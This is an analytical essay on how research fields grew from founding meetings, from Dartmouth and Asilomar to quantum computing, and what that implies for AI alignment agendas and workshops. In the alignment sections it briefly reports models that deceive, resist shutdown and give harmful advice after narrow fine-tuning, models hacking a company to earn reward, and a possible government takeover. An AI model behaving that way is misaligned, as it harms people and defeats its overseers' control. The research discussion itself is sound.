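| Fusion reactors | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having programmes, which intensified a race |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The American government announced its interest, after Shor's algorithm |
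| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* described the first designed circuits |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several groups were at work, and a national funding programme began |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Lab-grown meat | 2013 | A public event unveiled a prototype burger |

The median time from the first deliberate work on the technology to this point was 18 years, with a range of 5 to 63. These times depend heavily on the starting date. Lab-grown meat took 63 years because the count starts in the 1950s, when one man began trying to make it, long before most people had heard of the idea.

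Only one of the eight dates marks a research meeting, the Dartmouth workshop, and choosing it is one of the weakest judgements in the study. Snodin and Kinniment write that the participants agreed on the field's main foundations and aims, but the participants couldn't even agree to work on chess. Technical results and government interest appear much more often than meetings. Meetings may still have helped in ways a short summary omits. In genetic circuits, for example, government funding brought interested scientists together before the two papers appeared. Snodin and Kinniment call their accounts speculative and say they are not experts in these fields, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

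### The obvious methods

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how to help the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. He concluded that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these "often work". For academic research, he lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals.

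Of his cases, Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and most textbook writers were bioethicists. Foundations and government agencies had paid for the field's first institutes. One of these, the Kennedy Institute, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. He estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

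He also thinks they were lucky. The American Medical Association had for decades left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so when heart transplants and research scandals made those questions urgent, judges and officials had to look elsewhere for advice. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, and that bioethicists there had much less influence. If Baker is right, money and institutes had more effect where no established profession wanted the subject.

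Another case began with a workshop-sized meeting in 1938, when 26 scholars and other thinkers gathered to discuss a book by the journalist Walter Lippmann. One of them coined the word "neoliberalism" for the new kind of economic liberalism they wanted. The war interrupted the organisation they started, but Friedrich Hayek founded a successor, the Mont Pèlerin Society, in 1947. By about 1980, these ideas dominated economic policy in Britain and the United States. Muehlhauser suspects that the main reason was the support of large companies and rich people, who stood to gain from the policies. A field with no such beneficiaries might achieve much less, even if it copied everything else the neoliberals did.

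"Often" cannot be read as a success rate, because Muehlhauser chose cases partly for having good histories, which favours movements that became famous. He also read or skimmed the sources quickly for everything except bioethics. His finding is still useful evidence against the idea that founding a field takes some unusual trick.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Companies have offered it since the 1960s but had preserved only about 250 people by the time he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology, which Snodin and Kinniment call atomically precise manufacturing, is Eric Drexler's proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. It and a programme to repair the damage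 of ageing are the two fields in their study that never became established.

Supporters of both ideas wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and were good at getting attention. This annoyed scientists in the neighboring fields of cryobiology (the study of how cold affects living things) and chemistry. Some of them wrongly suspected that the publicity was also bringing in a lot of money. The supporters made matters worse by speaking dismissively of these fields, where they might otherwise have found recruits.

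The established scientists then tried to keep the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who was not a neutral source, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to exclude people involved in cryonics and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

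Muehlhauser is very unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Frickel and Gross would expect the quarrels to do harm, because a movement has to address what people in neighbouring fields care about. But one of Muehlhauser's cases shows that a field can succeed despite rudeness. When economists began to analyse the law, Richard Posner would study a subject such as family law for six weeks and then explain why everything its specialists believed was wrong. The economic analysis of law still entered the mainstream of American law schools, helped by foundation money and the organiser Henry Manne. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended Manne's courses.

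Posner at least published arguments that lawyers could check and answer in their own journals. DNA nanotechnology offers a similar contrast with Drexler's proposal, because it also involves building very small structures to a design. Ned Seeman worked on it for about 20 years, developing new techniques and making impressive structures that had no practical use. Other laboratories joined in when better tools arrived in the early 2000s. The comparison is imperfect because Seeman had also picked a much easier goal, but that goal allowed him to show chemists working structures long before the field formed.

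## What separates the meetings that led to lasting fields

Two cases that are alike in most ways, such as Seeman's nanotechnology and Drexler's, are more informative about causes than a dozen with little in common. The seven founding stories allow three such comparisons: the NATO conferences at Garmisch and Rome, the Santa Fe Institute's economics workshop and its failed research networks, and quantum computing before and after 1994. The other cases differ in so many ways that they are mainly useful for ruling out possible causes.

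In the table, alignment has two rows because MIRI's workshops and the Puerto Rico conference led to different kinds of research.

| Meeting | Agreed definition | Distinctive name | Open-problem list | Exemplar at or soon after the meeting | Money for the meeting | Money in the next five years | Full-time recruits | Follow-on institution | State after ten and twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
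| Macy, 1946–53 | No | Cybernetics | No | McCulloch–Pitts neuron (1943) | Macy Foundation | None known for the group | Very few | Illinois laboratory, 1958 | 1963: a name and one strong US laboratory. 1973: most signs of a field, mostly fragile |
| Dartmouth, 1956 | No, only a broad conjecture | Artificial intelligence | Seven topics | Logic Theorist | Rockefeller, $7,500 | Universities and IBM; large grants from 1963 | Yes | Groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie | 1966: three strong groups. 1976: established |
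| Garmisch and Rome, 1968–69 | No | Software engineering | Long list of topics | None for large projects | NATO | No joint programme | Yes, mostly people who had not attended | Working group, 1969; open conference, 1975 | 1978–79: conference, journal, first degrees. 1988–89: established |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Yes, of risk levels | No new one | Yes, on safety | Safer bacteria and viruses | Two US agencies | NIH | Biologists already had posts | NIH advisory committee | 1985 and 1995: rules and committee in place, no separate field |
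| Physics of Computation, 1981 | No | Not yet | One question from Feynman | None for quantum computers until the 1990s | MIT, IBM, Xerox and two US agencies | Very little | Very few | None until 1992 | 1991: almost nothing. 2001: established |
| Santa Fe, 1984 | No | Complexity | Candidate topics | Arthur's lock-in model, in economics | Two foundations, $50,000 | Two US agencies and Citicorp | A few | The institute itself | 1994: about ten institutes. 2005: about forty, few degrees |
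| MIRI workshops, from 2012 | No | Agent foundations | Yes | FairBot | MIRI | Charitable donors | A few, at MIRI | MIRI's research team, later closed | After ten: small, few posts |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | No | AI safety, AI alignment | Research priorities | None | Jaan Tallinn | Musk, Open Philanthropy | Yes | Grant programme, workshops at large conferences | After ten: established |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For instance, the Logic Theorist counts as Dartmouth's exemplar, although RAND issued the report on it just before the workshop.

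Eight rows are also too few to single out a cause. If someone filled in the eight columns of possible causes yes or no by coin toss, there would be about one chance in four that at least one column matched the fields' success or failure in seven or more rows. The real columns overlap, because a group with money can hire people, and those people can start an institution. Most of the meetings are famous because something came of them, so there are few failures to compare with the successes.

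Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The Santa Fe Institute published its own history, and Umpleby was once president of the society whose decline he describes. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy warned that he was relying on memory without consulting documents, and he thought the question needed a historian. Historians can be misled too. Hellige complains that histories of software engineering are "highly fixated" on Garmisch and Rome and usually adopt the organisers' view of them. The most believable witnesses are those who play down events they could have boasted about. Whitaker, for example, writing on the American Society for Cybernetics website, called the usual story of the Macy conferences a mythology.

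### Definitions, goals and names

None of the groups that founded a lasting field agreed on a definition of it first. The Macy group argued over its basic terms for years, and the field it founded was fragile. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on more than any other group did, but on safety rules rather than a definition of their field.

AI, software engineering and quantum computing each had a goal that an outsider could understand. McCarthy and colleagues wanted machines to "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", so someone who had never met them could tell that a chess program was relevant. Newcomers had much less guidance from "feedback" and "complexity", which fit so many things. Despite their shared name, the original cyberneticians split into what Umpleby counts as roughly four traditions, which went into computer science, electrical engineering, the study of the observer,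 and the social sciences. But a clear goal isn't enough, since agent foundations had one and stayed small.

The Garmisch and Rome meetings allow a closer comparison. They took place a year apart, with the same sponsor and subject, a similar mix of employers and many of the same participants. At Garmisch, the participants mostly compared their troubles and left the editors a clear outline for the report. In Rome they discussed techniques, which were apparently harder to agree on, and left Randell and his co-editor no such outline.

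The bad mood in Rome may have had other causes. Garmisch had the excitement of a first meeting, and Haigh quotes Dijkstra's remark that he had never seen 24 of the 55 people there before. Rome also had 21 observers, secretaries and other extra people, up from seven at Garmisch. The same field followed both conferences, so failing to agree on techniques did not stop software engineering from growing.

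Naming a field is easier than defining it, but the importance of a name is easy to overrate. Meyer (2013), in *The origin of "software engineering"*, found the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger using the term more than two years before the Garmisch conference, and Randell recalls that it was still practically unknown in 1968. The conference did help the term catch on. Randell writes that everyone there accepted it as the name of something they needed and did not yet have. A year later, some people in Rome already talked as if the subject existed, though it is hard to identify a technical advance that would justify the change.

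Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* describes artificial intelligence as originally "an intellectual brand invented to win funding" for the summer workshop at Dartmouth. McCarthy thought the name mattered a great deal, and claimed that the organisations that resisted it longest contributed little to the subject. But Newell and Simon did the most important early work while calling it complex information processing. Quantum computing had no name of its own in 1981, and its later difficulties had other causes. A name helps people find one another and explain their work to funders, but none of these cases suggests that a field failed for lack of one.

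### What happened to the lists

Lists of problems had a mixed record. The Dartmouth list omitted game playing and theorem proving, and the leading AI laboratories neglected one of its topics, neural networks, for decades. Hindsight can also make a list look more influential than it was. Zach (2006), in *Dartmouth AI Conference 50 Years Ago*, picks out the fourth topic, the size of a calculation, as perhaps the most interesting one for logicians. It seems to anticipate computational complexity theory, but the people who later built that theory probably did not have the Dartmouth list in mind.

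The Garmisch list was a better guide to later research. Costs, schedules and quality control did become central to software engineering, although many of the leading participants had little to do with that. The list seems to have been accurate because it recorded problems that companies with large projects already had. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had a similar advantage, since it described faults that people building learning systems were likely to run into.

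Biologists soon answered the most urgent questions from Asilomar. Lloyd answered Feynman's question about a universal quantum simulator only after fifteen years, when Shor had already drawn people into the field. Most of the topics proposed for research networks at Santa Fe led nowhere. The lists that predicted a lot of later work mostly described something that people outside the meeting already needed. MIRI's list is a partial exception, because some logicians and game theorists still work on its problems despite very little outside demand.

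### Quantum computing before and after 1994

In early 1994, quantum computing already had Feynman's idea, Deutsch's precise definition of a quantum computer, and two small series of meetings, but hardly anyone worked on it. Shor found his algorithms in April. The idea and the people were much the same a month later, so of the seven cases, this is the closest to an experiment.

The news spread quickly. Shor gave a talk on discrete logarithms at Bell Laboratories on a Tuesday. That weekend, Umesh Vazirani telephoned him to say he had heard that Shor could factor large numbers. This misreported the talk, but Shor had worked out how to factor them by the time Vazirani called.

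In May about 40 people met in Santa Fe for a workshop on complexity, entropy and the physics of information, where Vazirani presented Shor's algorithm. According to Science News' *Shor's code-breaking algorithm inspired reflections on quantum information*, the organisers had planned the workshop months earlier, so it would have taken place without Shor's result. But Shor recalls that NIST arranged its August workshop in response to his discovery.

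Other researchers could also build on the work at once. When Shor moved on to error correction, he and Andrew Steane independently found the same seven-qubit code. Groups at Los Alamos and IBM each searched by computer for a shorter one and found five-qubit codes that looked different but were equivalent. Shor and his colleagues then developed a general theory of such codes, and Daniel Gottesman developed one separately. Groups that keep making the same discoveries probably share an idea of what a good problem looks like, which is what Kuhn thought exemplars provide.

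Shor's algorithm complicates this comparison because it also threatened the codes that governments and banks relied on. Physics Today's *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm* credits the algorithm with interesting policymakers as well as scientists. Daniel Simon's slightly earlier algorithm helps separate the effect of the threat from the effect of having an exemplar. Shor could build on it directly, but it solved only a contrived problem, and a conference rejected it. An exemplar seems to attract many people only if it solves a problem they want solved.

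The other cases mostly fit this pattern. FairBot is easy for a logician to copy, but few people outside a small circle need programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other. The McCulloch–Pitts neuron was published three years before the Macy conferences began, and it did more for computing and AI than for cybernetics. The Logic Theorist is the best supporting case after Shor's algorithm, because students could use its method on problems they already cared about. Software engineering is the main evidence against the pattern, since it grew without an agreed example of how to run a large project. Its customers needed help whether or not researchers had a model solution.

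### First grants and later ones

All of these meetings were funded, so having a first grant can't explain why their results differed. The amount of funding doesn't explain much either, because the 1981 conference had five sponsors and was followed by thirteen quiet years. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, writes that the Rockefeller grant to McCarthy "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge", but McCarthy doubted that the project had spent all of it.

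Funding after the meeting correlates more closely with success, but it often followed results. ARPA began paying for AI in 1963, seven years after the Logic Theorist. According to Defense Media Network, the projects at MIT and Stanford included work on proving mathematical theorems, which Newell and Simon had already shown a computer could do. American intelligence agencies likewise started funding quantum computing after Shor showed that a quantum computer could, in principle, break widely used encryption.

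Later grants can also have little lasting effect. In the late 1970s the National Science Foundation funded computer discussions among cyberneticians and systems researchers. Umpleby, who ran the group, reports that it lasted three years. When the grant ended, the universities refused to pay the telephone charges.

The Santa Fe Institute's experience is better evidence that later money can make a difference. Its founders tried to start research networks and an economics programme at about the same time. The networks never got beyond what David Pines called "our own personal networks", but the programme, which had Citicorp's money and a resident leader, was still running when German wrote the institute's history.

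The comparison can't separate the effect of the money from that of the leader. Immunology had no sponsor like Citicorp but lasted better than most of the other network topics, probably because Los Alamos already paid people to work on it. This is slight evidence that steady salaries may matter more than their source. Muehlhauser also found that young fields vary greatly in who funds them. The environmental and animal advocacy movements, for example, grew mostly on money from many small donors.

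### Jobs in more than one place

The column for full-time recruits matches the fields' later condition better than any other column. Part of this match is automatic, because paid posts are one of the signs of a lasting field, but asking how many employers a young field had is still useful.

AI researchers had groups at two universities by the time IBM turned against the subject. American cybernetics, which depended heavily on the Illinois laboratory, and agent foundations, which depended on MIRI, had much less to fall back on. Having several employers may itself result from demand, which weakens this evidence, but the pattern fits the cases in which a field had to survive a serious loss.

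To fill posts, a field also needs newcomers. The Macy conferences produced very few apart from von Foerster.

The working group on programming methodology that followed Garmisch was invitation-only, and Haigh reports that eight of its nine founders had recently worked on Algol 68, the language whose design had divided their old committee. In 1976 the group let in several guests, including Mary Shaw, and Dijkstra wrote afterwards that the meeting had "largely been wasted". Officials in its parent organisation thought of it as "an elite discussion group with no output". This was unfair, since its members published some of the classic papers on programming. But most people entered software engineering through open conferences and university courses, and Shaw became one of the field's leading academics.

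The Santa Fe Institute was much more open. Li Vigni found that the directors of complexity institutes in Lyon and Barcelona had also been external professors at Santa Fe. Other founders had read its publications or worked with its former members. This openness spread the name and methods but didn't create many full-time careers, because most members of these centres kept jobs elsewhere.

### Fields that were forming anyway

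These comparisons may give the meetings too much credit. Perhaps a field forms when a new tool, an urgent need or a striking result makes some kind of work possible and worth funding. The people doing that work hold meetings, and someone later picks one as the field's beginning. On this view, a founding workshop is a result of the field's growth, like its first journal.

Software engineering fits this explanation well. Companies and governments already needed help with large programs, and the guests at Garmisch came largely from an existing community. According to Haigh, all nine of the conference's group leaders had ties to Algol. Eleven members of the Algol committee had publicly opposed its new language or resigned over it, and eight of them attended at least one of the NATO conferences. Haigh suspects they wanted to leave Algol behind while keeping the group they had built around it.

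AI and the biology behind Asilomar fit nearly as well. Newell and Simon did not need the AI workshop, and Katja Grace, who studied the Asilomar conference for MIRI, describes recombinant DNA technology as only a few years old at the time but progressing quickly. Whitaker thinks the social scientists at the 1942 meeting might have spread the ideas of cybernetics without the Macy conferences, only more slowly.

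Complexity research fits the pattern only partly. The historian Franck Varenne, whom Li Vigni quotes, gives much of the credit to the sudden spread of personal computers through laboratories in the 1980s. Wolfram recalls that Peter Carruthers of Los Alamos, one of the Santa Fe founders, had been encouraging him to start his own institute. Something like the Santa Fe Institute may therefore have been on its way.

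Li Vigni objects that computers explain how people could simulate complex systems, but not why they organised themselves around the idea. Physicists in Dresden and Paris presumably had computers too, yet they never tried to turn complexity into a separate discipline, as the Santa Fe founders did.

The simple explanation that a meeting is a symptom of a field's growth doesn't fit quantum computing, because no field was forming at the time of the Endicott House conference in 1981, and growth began thirteen years later. It also doesn't easily explain Asilomar's safety rules or the Puerto Rico grants. Both followed a particular meeting within days, and the people responsible said that the meeting had influenced them. But NIH had already set up its committee and Musk was already worried about AI, so the meetings may have affected the timing and details more than whether there were any rules or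 grants.

Muehlhauser concluded that fields "vary hugely" in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events, and these cases do too. Agent foundations had an entry in almost every column of the table, but with little outside demand it stayed small.

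## What the cases imply for alignment agendas without a shared paradigm

Software engineering grew without a shared paradigm because people with large programs needed help. Research on aligning machine-learning systems has grown in much the same way. Researchers still disagree about what would count as solving the problem, and for several years they have argued over whether this disagreement is a defect worth trying to fix.

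### Whether to look for a paradigm

Some people who apply Kuhn's model to AI safety think researchers can solve alignment only after reaching what he called normal science, in which everyone works on puzzles of an agreed kind. In 2022 this looked a long way off. Some researchers worked on agent foundations, which studies idealised reasoners. Others studied machines that have to work out what a person wants while helping them, or looked for ways to align systems built much like existing ones. They had no agreed way to decide which approach was best. They have been compared to alchemists, who shared an aim but had no reliable methods.

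The comparison gives little guidance on how to turn alchemy into chemistry. In Kuhn's example of electricity, Franklin was trying to explain the Leyden jar, not to find a paradigm. Kuhn also made an exception for technology, and alignment researchers want to build something that works, so their subject may not need a paradigm in the way physics does.

Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, worries that people who seek a paradigm will settle on a definition of the problem too early. They might imitate the natural sciences and lose sight of whether their results are useful, or commit to one picture of future AI. For example, if everyone had adopted MIRI's focus on idealised reasoners in 2013, most of them would have had to start again when neural networks became dominant.

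Shimi prefers to divide each agenda into its assumptions about AI systems, its account of good behaviour, and its method for producing that behaviour. Two agendas that look incompatible may then differ in only one part. A reader replied that this scheme was itself a way of making the field paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed.

Another proposal is an annual conference where researchers examine the assumptions behind rival agendas. Physicists seldom need one, because rival theories usually predict different results and someone can do the experiment. Alignment researchers often disagree about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so more work within each agenda may not settle their disagreements. Participants would only have to say whether each agenda would help if it succeeded, not which one is best. The proposer was unsure that the conference was a good idea. It would need experienced researchers,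 whose time is also the most valuable for ordinary research.

The Macy and Rome conferences give reason to doubt that a conference on foundations would succeed, though the Macy group did settle the few questions that had a checkable answer. Such a conference would therefore probably do best to look for experiments on current AI systems for which two agendas predict different results.

This would help only if current systems resemble future ones in the ways that matter. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks they do in one important respect. Some models already try to hack into a company to earn their reward, and he thinks a model trying to take over a government could be doing the same thing with more intelligence. The most pessimistic researchers think a method's success on weaker systems is no evidence that it will work on much stronger ones.

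### Looking where the light is

Alignment researcher John Wentworth once hoped that the field would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he calls that hope "basically dead". He compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, a newcomer called Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Another newcomer, Bob, works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small results, and stays. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and anyone who gets no results in a given year leaves. If 20 per cent of those on hard problems and 80 per cent of those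 on easier ones get results each year, then after two years 2 people will still be working on hard problems and 32 on easier ones, even if the hard problems are much more important.

He also thinks that people flinch from a problem when they see no way to start. To fix this, he would recruit people about as skilled as physics PhD graduates instead of relying on effective altruism student clubs. He wants them to have their own community, mostly separate from the existing field, and names the ILIAD conference as an early example.

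One later reviewer of Wentworth's post *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that choosing problems people can make progress on is often correct, and that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer found much of the post insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can do important work by following their curiosity. One reply to the post adds a historical cause, saying that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed.

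The phage group gives some support to Wentworth's recruiting plan, because so many of the group's members were physicists. But those physicists studied viruses partly because viruses are about the simplest things that have genes. They started with an easy case, and what they learned also applied to more complicated organisms. Similarly, Daniel Simon's contrived problem helped Shor find a way to factor large numbers.

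An easier problem is a good choice if its solution helps with the harder one. Shor knew within weeks that Simon's idea had helped, but alignment researchers may not find out whether their easier problems helped until someone has built a dangerous system. This delay makes Wentworth's complaint more serious than it would be in most sciences, though it doesn't show that his colleagues have chosen badly.

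Separation also has disadvantages. Drexler's supporters were dismissive of chemists and got little help from them, and Wentworth admits he is being unfair to the researchers he criticises. A separate conference would do less harm if its participants also published where machine-learning researchers could read and respond to their work.

### Methods that rivals share

Some alignment research already has exemplars. One is emergent misalignment, in which a language model given extra training on one narrow antisocial task may also start to deceive people, resist being shut down and give harmful advice, none of which it was trained to do. Anyone who can train a model can repeat the experiment with a different task or try to find a cure. A review of the field in 2025 lists 17 papers on emergent misalignment under *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* and 10 on agent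 foundations, a much older subject, under *Theory*.

Researchers at competing organisations can also agree on a list of problems, as some have done for interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT.

Researchers who share experiments can still disagree about progress. Christiano divides most current research into influencing how models generalise from their training, preventing them from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A reader replied that most of what people call alignment techniques is ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for good behaviour, and doubted that the field had any good techniques for detecting misalignment.

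"Pre-paradigmatic" describes alignment research as a whole better than a specialty like interpretability. Researchers in a specialty may share methods and problems, but the field has no agreed way to judge whether their results would make a superhuman system safe.

### Checking one agenda: singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a useful agenda to check against the earlier cases because it is theoretical, like agent foundations, but deals with real neural networks. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to the steam engine, which engineers built before they had the science to prevent disasters.

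A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training searches for values that give a low error. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory measures how much those values can change while the error stays low.

Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its error is *x*² + *y*². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε, so reducing ε to a hundredth reduces the area to a hundredth. If the error is just *x*², *y* doesn't matter, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so the same reduction in ε reduces the area only to a tenth. In general, the volume of low-error settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower λ means a simpler solution, because fewer details have to be exactly right.

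With *n* training examples and an average error *L*, each solution has an approximate cost of

*nL* + λ ln *n*

Under the theory, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and an error of 0.02, and a complicated one has λ = 25 and no error. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 55 for the simple solution and 173 for the complicated one. With 100,000 examples, it is about 2,058 for the simple solution and 288 for the complicated one. The complicated solution becomes the preferred one at about 9,100 examples.

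Researchers have seen something like this in practice. According to *Timaeus in 2024*, a progress report by the main organisation working on the theory, small networks learning to fit straight-line relationships first learned a general method, then later replaced it with one that relied on memorising their training examples. The theory explains this change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

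This matters for alignment because two networks can behave identically in training for different reasons. A network that checks whether brackets match could pass many tests just by counting them, but it would also accept "())(", which has equal numbers of each kind in the wrong order. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers changed the training data to choose which of two methods a network learned for this kind of task. They also made a small language model develop an internal circuit earlier or later. Their reasoning assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions the theory favours, which may not always be true.

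The table checks the agenda against the features compared earlier.

| Feature | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|
| Goal an outsider can understand | Partly: to predict and control what a network learns from its data |
| Distinctive name | Yes, along with "developmental interpretability" for one application |
| Open-problem list | Yes, with learning materials for newcomers |
| Exemplar | Yes: finding hidden stages of training by estimating λ |
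| Later money | $145,000 at the start in 2023, about $2.5 million for 2025 |
| Full-time recruits | A few: Timaeus grew from four people to eight by early 2025 |
| More than one employer | Barely: Timaeus and a closely connected group in Melbourne |
| Outside demand | Some from the British government, little sign of commercial demand |

Meetings played a modest part in this. *Timaeus's First Four Months* lists a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam in September 2023 and a seven-day conference in Oxford. Researchers had mostly finished the first two papers before Timaeus started that October. After the conference, the Oxford organisers spent two more days showing senior researchers some long-term open problems, which was sensible because Timaeus said it was short of people who could lead projects. Timaeus also published free software, so people could start work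 without being invited to a meeting.

Experiments can correct the agenda, a strength the Macy group lacked. Timaeus began by asking whether anyone could estimate λ for large networks, and whether networks form their internal structure in sudden transitions. Estimates worked on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, and later on models with billions. The transitions were not always sudden, so the researchers began to call them "developmental stages". *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that groups of related responses found in a small language model also appeared in models about 100 times larger. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) connects the theory with a much more popular area of research.

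The field's main weakness is limited outside demand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* includes the subject in the institute's research agenda, and the institute has worked with Timaeus. But Timaeus acknowledged in its report on 2024 that correct predictions about networks might not make AI safer. Controlling a toy task is also still far from making a widely used system safe. If the methods helped AI companies train better models, the companies would have a reason to hire people who understand them, and the field would probably grow. But the companies might use it mostly to make AI more capable.

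### When an AI can solve the list

An agenda with a good list of mathematical problems may no longer need people to solve all of them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to one AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, though the company soon withdrew three of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes these figures and estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

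At $100 to $1,000 per problem, an organiser with 30 precisely stated problems and access to a similar model could try them all for $3,000 to $30,000. If the problems were about as hard as OpenAI's, the organiser could expect a solution or some progress on about three. The Future of Life Institute spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, so it would make sense to try the list on a model before inviting anyone.

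One reason to have a list of open problems is that newcomers learn a field's methods by working on them, and some of those newcomers stay. If an AI solves a problem overnight, nobody joins the field by working on it, and if the AI solves the easiest problems first, beginners have less to start on. A published solution could still attract people, though. Shor found his algorithm on his own, and others joined the field because they could understand and use it.

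In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of results, they could do many new things, some of them practical. He gives this as one reason to keep human understanding central. He also recently announced a university course on AI alignment theory, which could train people to read AI-written proofs. A workshop could do the same on a smaller scale by spending a few days on one such proof that seems important.

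People also still have to decide what to prove. Suppose researchers define a system as safe to switch off if it expects the same reward whether or not someone presses the switch. An AI might prove that a certain design meets this definition. But such a system has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks, so the theorem could be correct and the definition still be bad. A proof checker such as Lean would not catch this, because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Much of the achievement in the work on logical induction was also finding a good standard for a reasoner with limited time.

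Someone also has to judge whether a theorem applies to real systems. FairBot, for example, relies on a kind of proof that nobody can yet produce for a large neural network. An AI could prove many more theorems about FairBot without making progress on that problem.

A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that MIRI tried around 2012 to 2014 to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians, but did not know which were still open. A workshop could produce an up-to-date list that gives each problem's formal statement, why it matters and what a solution would change. Participants could give the statements to an AI in the evening and read the proofs in the morning. If the AI satisfied a definition in some useless way, they would know to change the definition. The virus specialists at Asilomar similarly used a night to design a safer version of lambda.

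AI systems may learn to choose good definitions too, but Christiano expects that, at least for a while, their conceptual work may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, human judgement about definitions will become scarcer relative to proofs, and workshops would do well to concentrate on it.

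### How much time a meeting has

Among the ten technological fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied, those that became self-sustaining took a median of 18 years to do so. An agenda that started in 2026 and took that long would become self-sustaining in 2044. A doctoral student who started in 2027 would probably finish about 12 years before that, in 2032.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much less time than that. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a lot. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

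If that forecast is right, new journals and degrees will come too late to help. Organisers should invite experienced people who can start work the following week, pay them for a year, and choose problems they can test on current systems. They should also invite people who train the leading AI systems, so that someone can use a result immediately. The Asilomar participants had this advantage, because NIH's new committee adopted their rules a day after the vote. Ideas can also spread quickly, as when NIST researchers had a working quantum gate about fifteen months after Shor's discovery.

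A short schedule also favours agendas that can fail quickly. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wants to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict it without running the network and counting the results. For example, researchers would analyse how a model works to predict how often it solves a certain kind of mathematical problem. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC also plans to hire someone to automate its research, and future workshops might need someone in that role too.

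In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a later median estimate for full automation, 2040. That leaves time for two generations of doctoral students, so repeated summer courses and posts at several universities would be worth paying for. But he also gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That chance is too large to ignore, so even someone who agrees with Erdil has reason to start some projects that could produce results within two years.

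Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it has effects. On their view, companies, hospitals and governments could take years to adopt a good method after researchers find it. If so, a meeting should include people who would have to use the results. The Garmisch organisers invited nobody who ran an ordinary company's computers, and Asilomar had too few experts on infectious disease. An alignment workshop could ask auditors and regulators what evidence would persuade them to stop a company from releasing a system, and use their answers to choose research problems.

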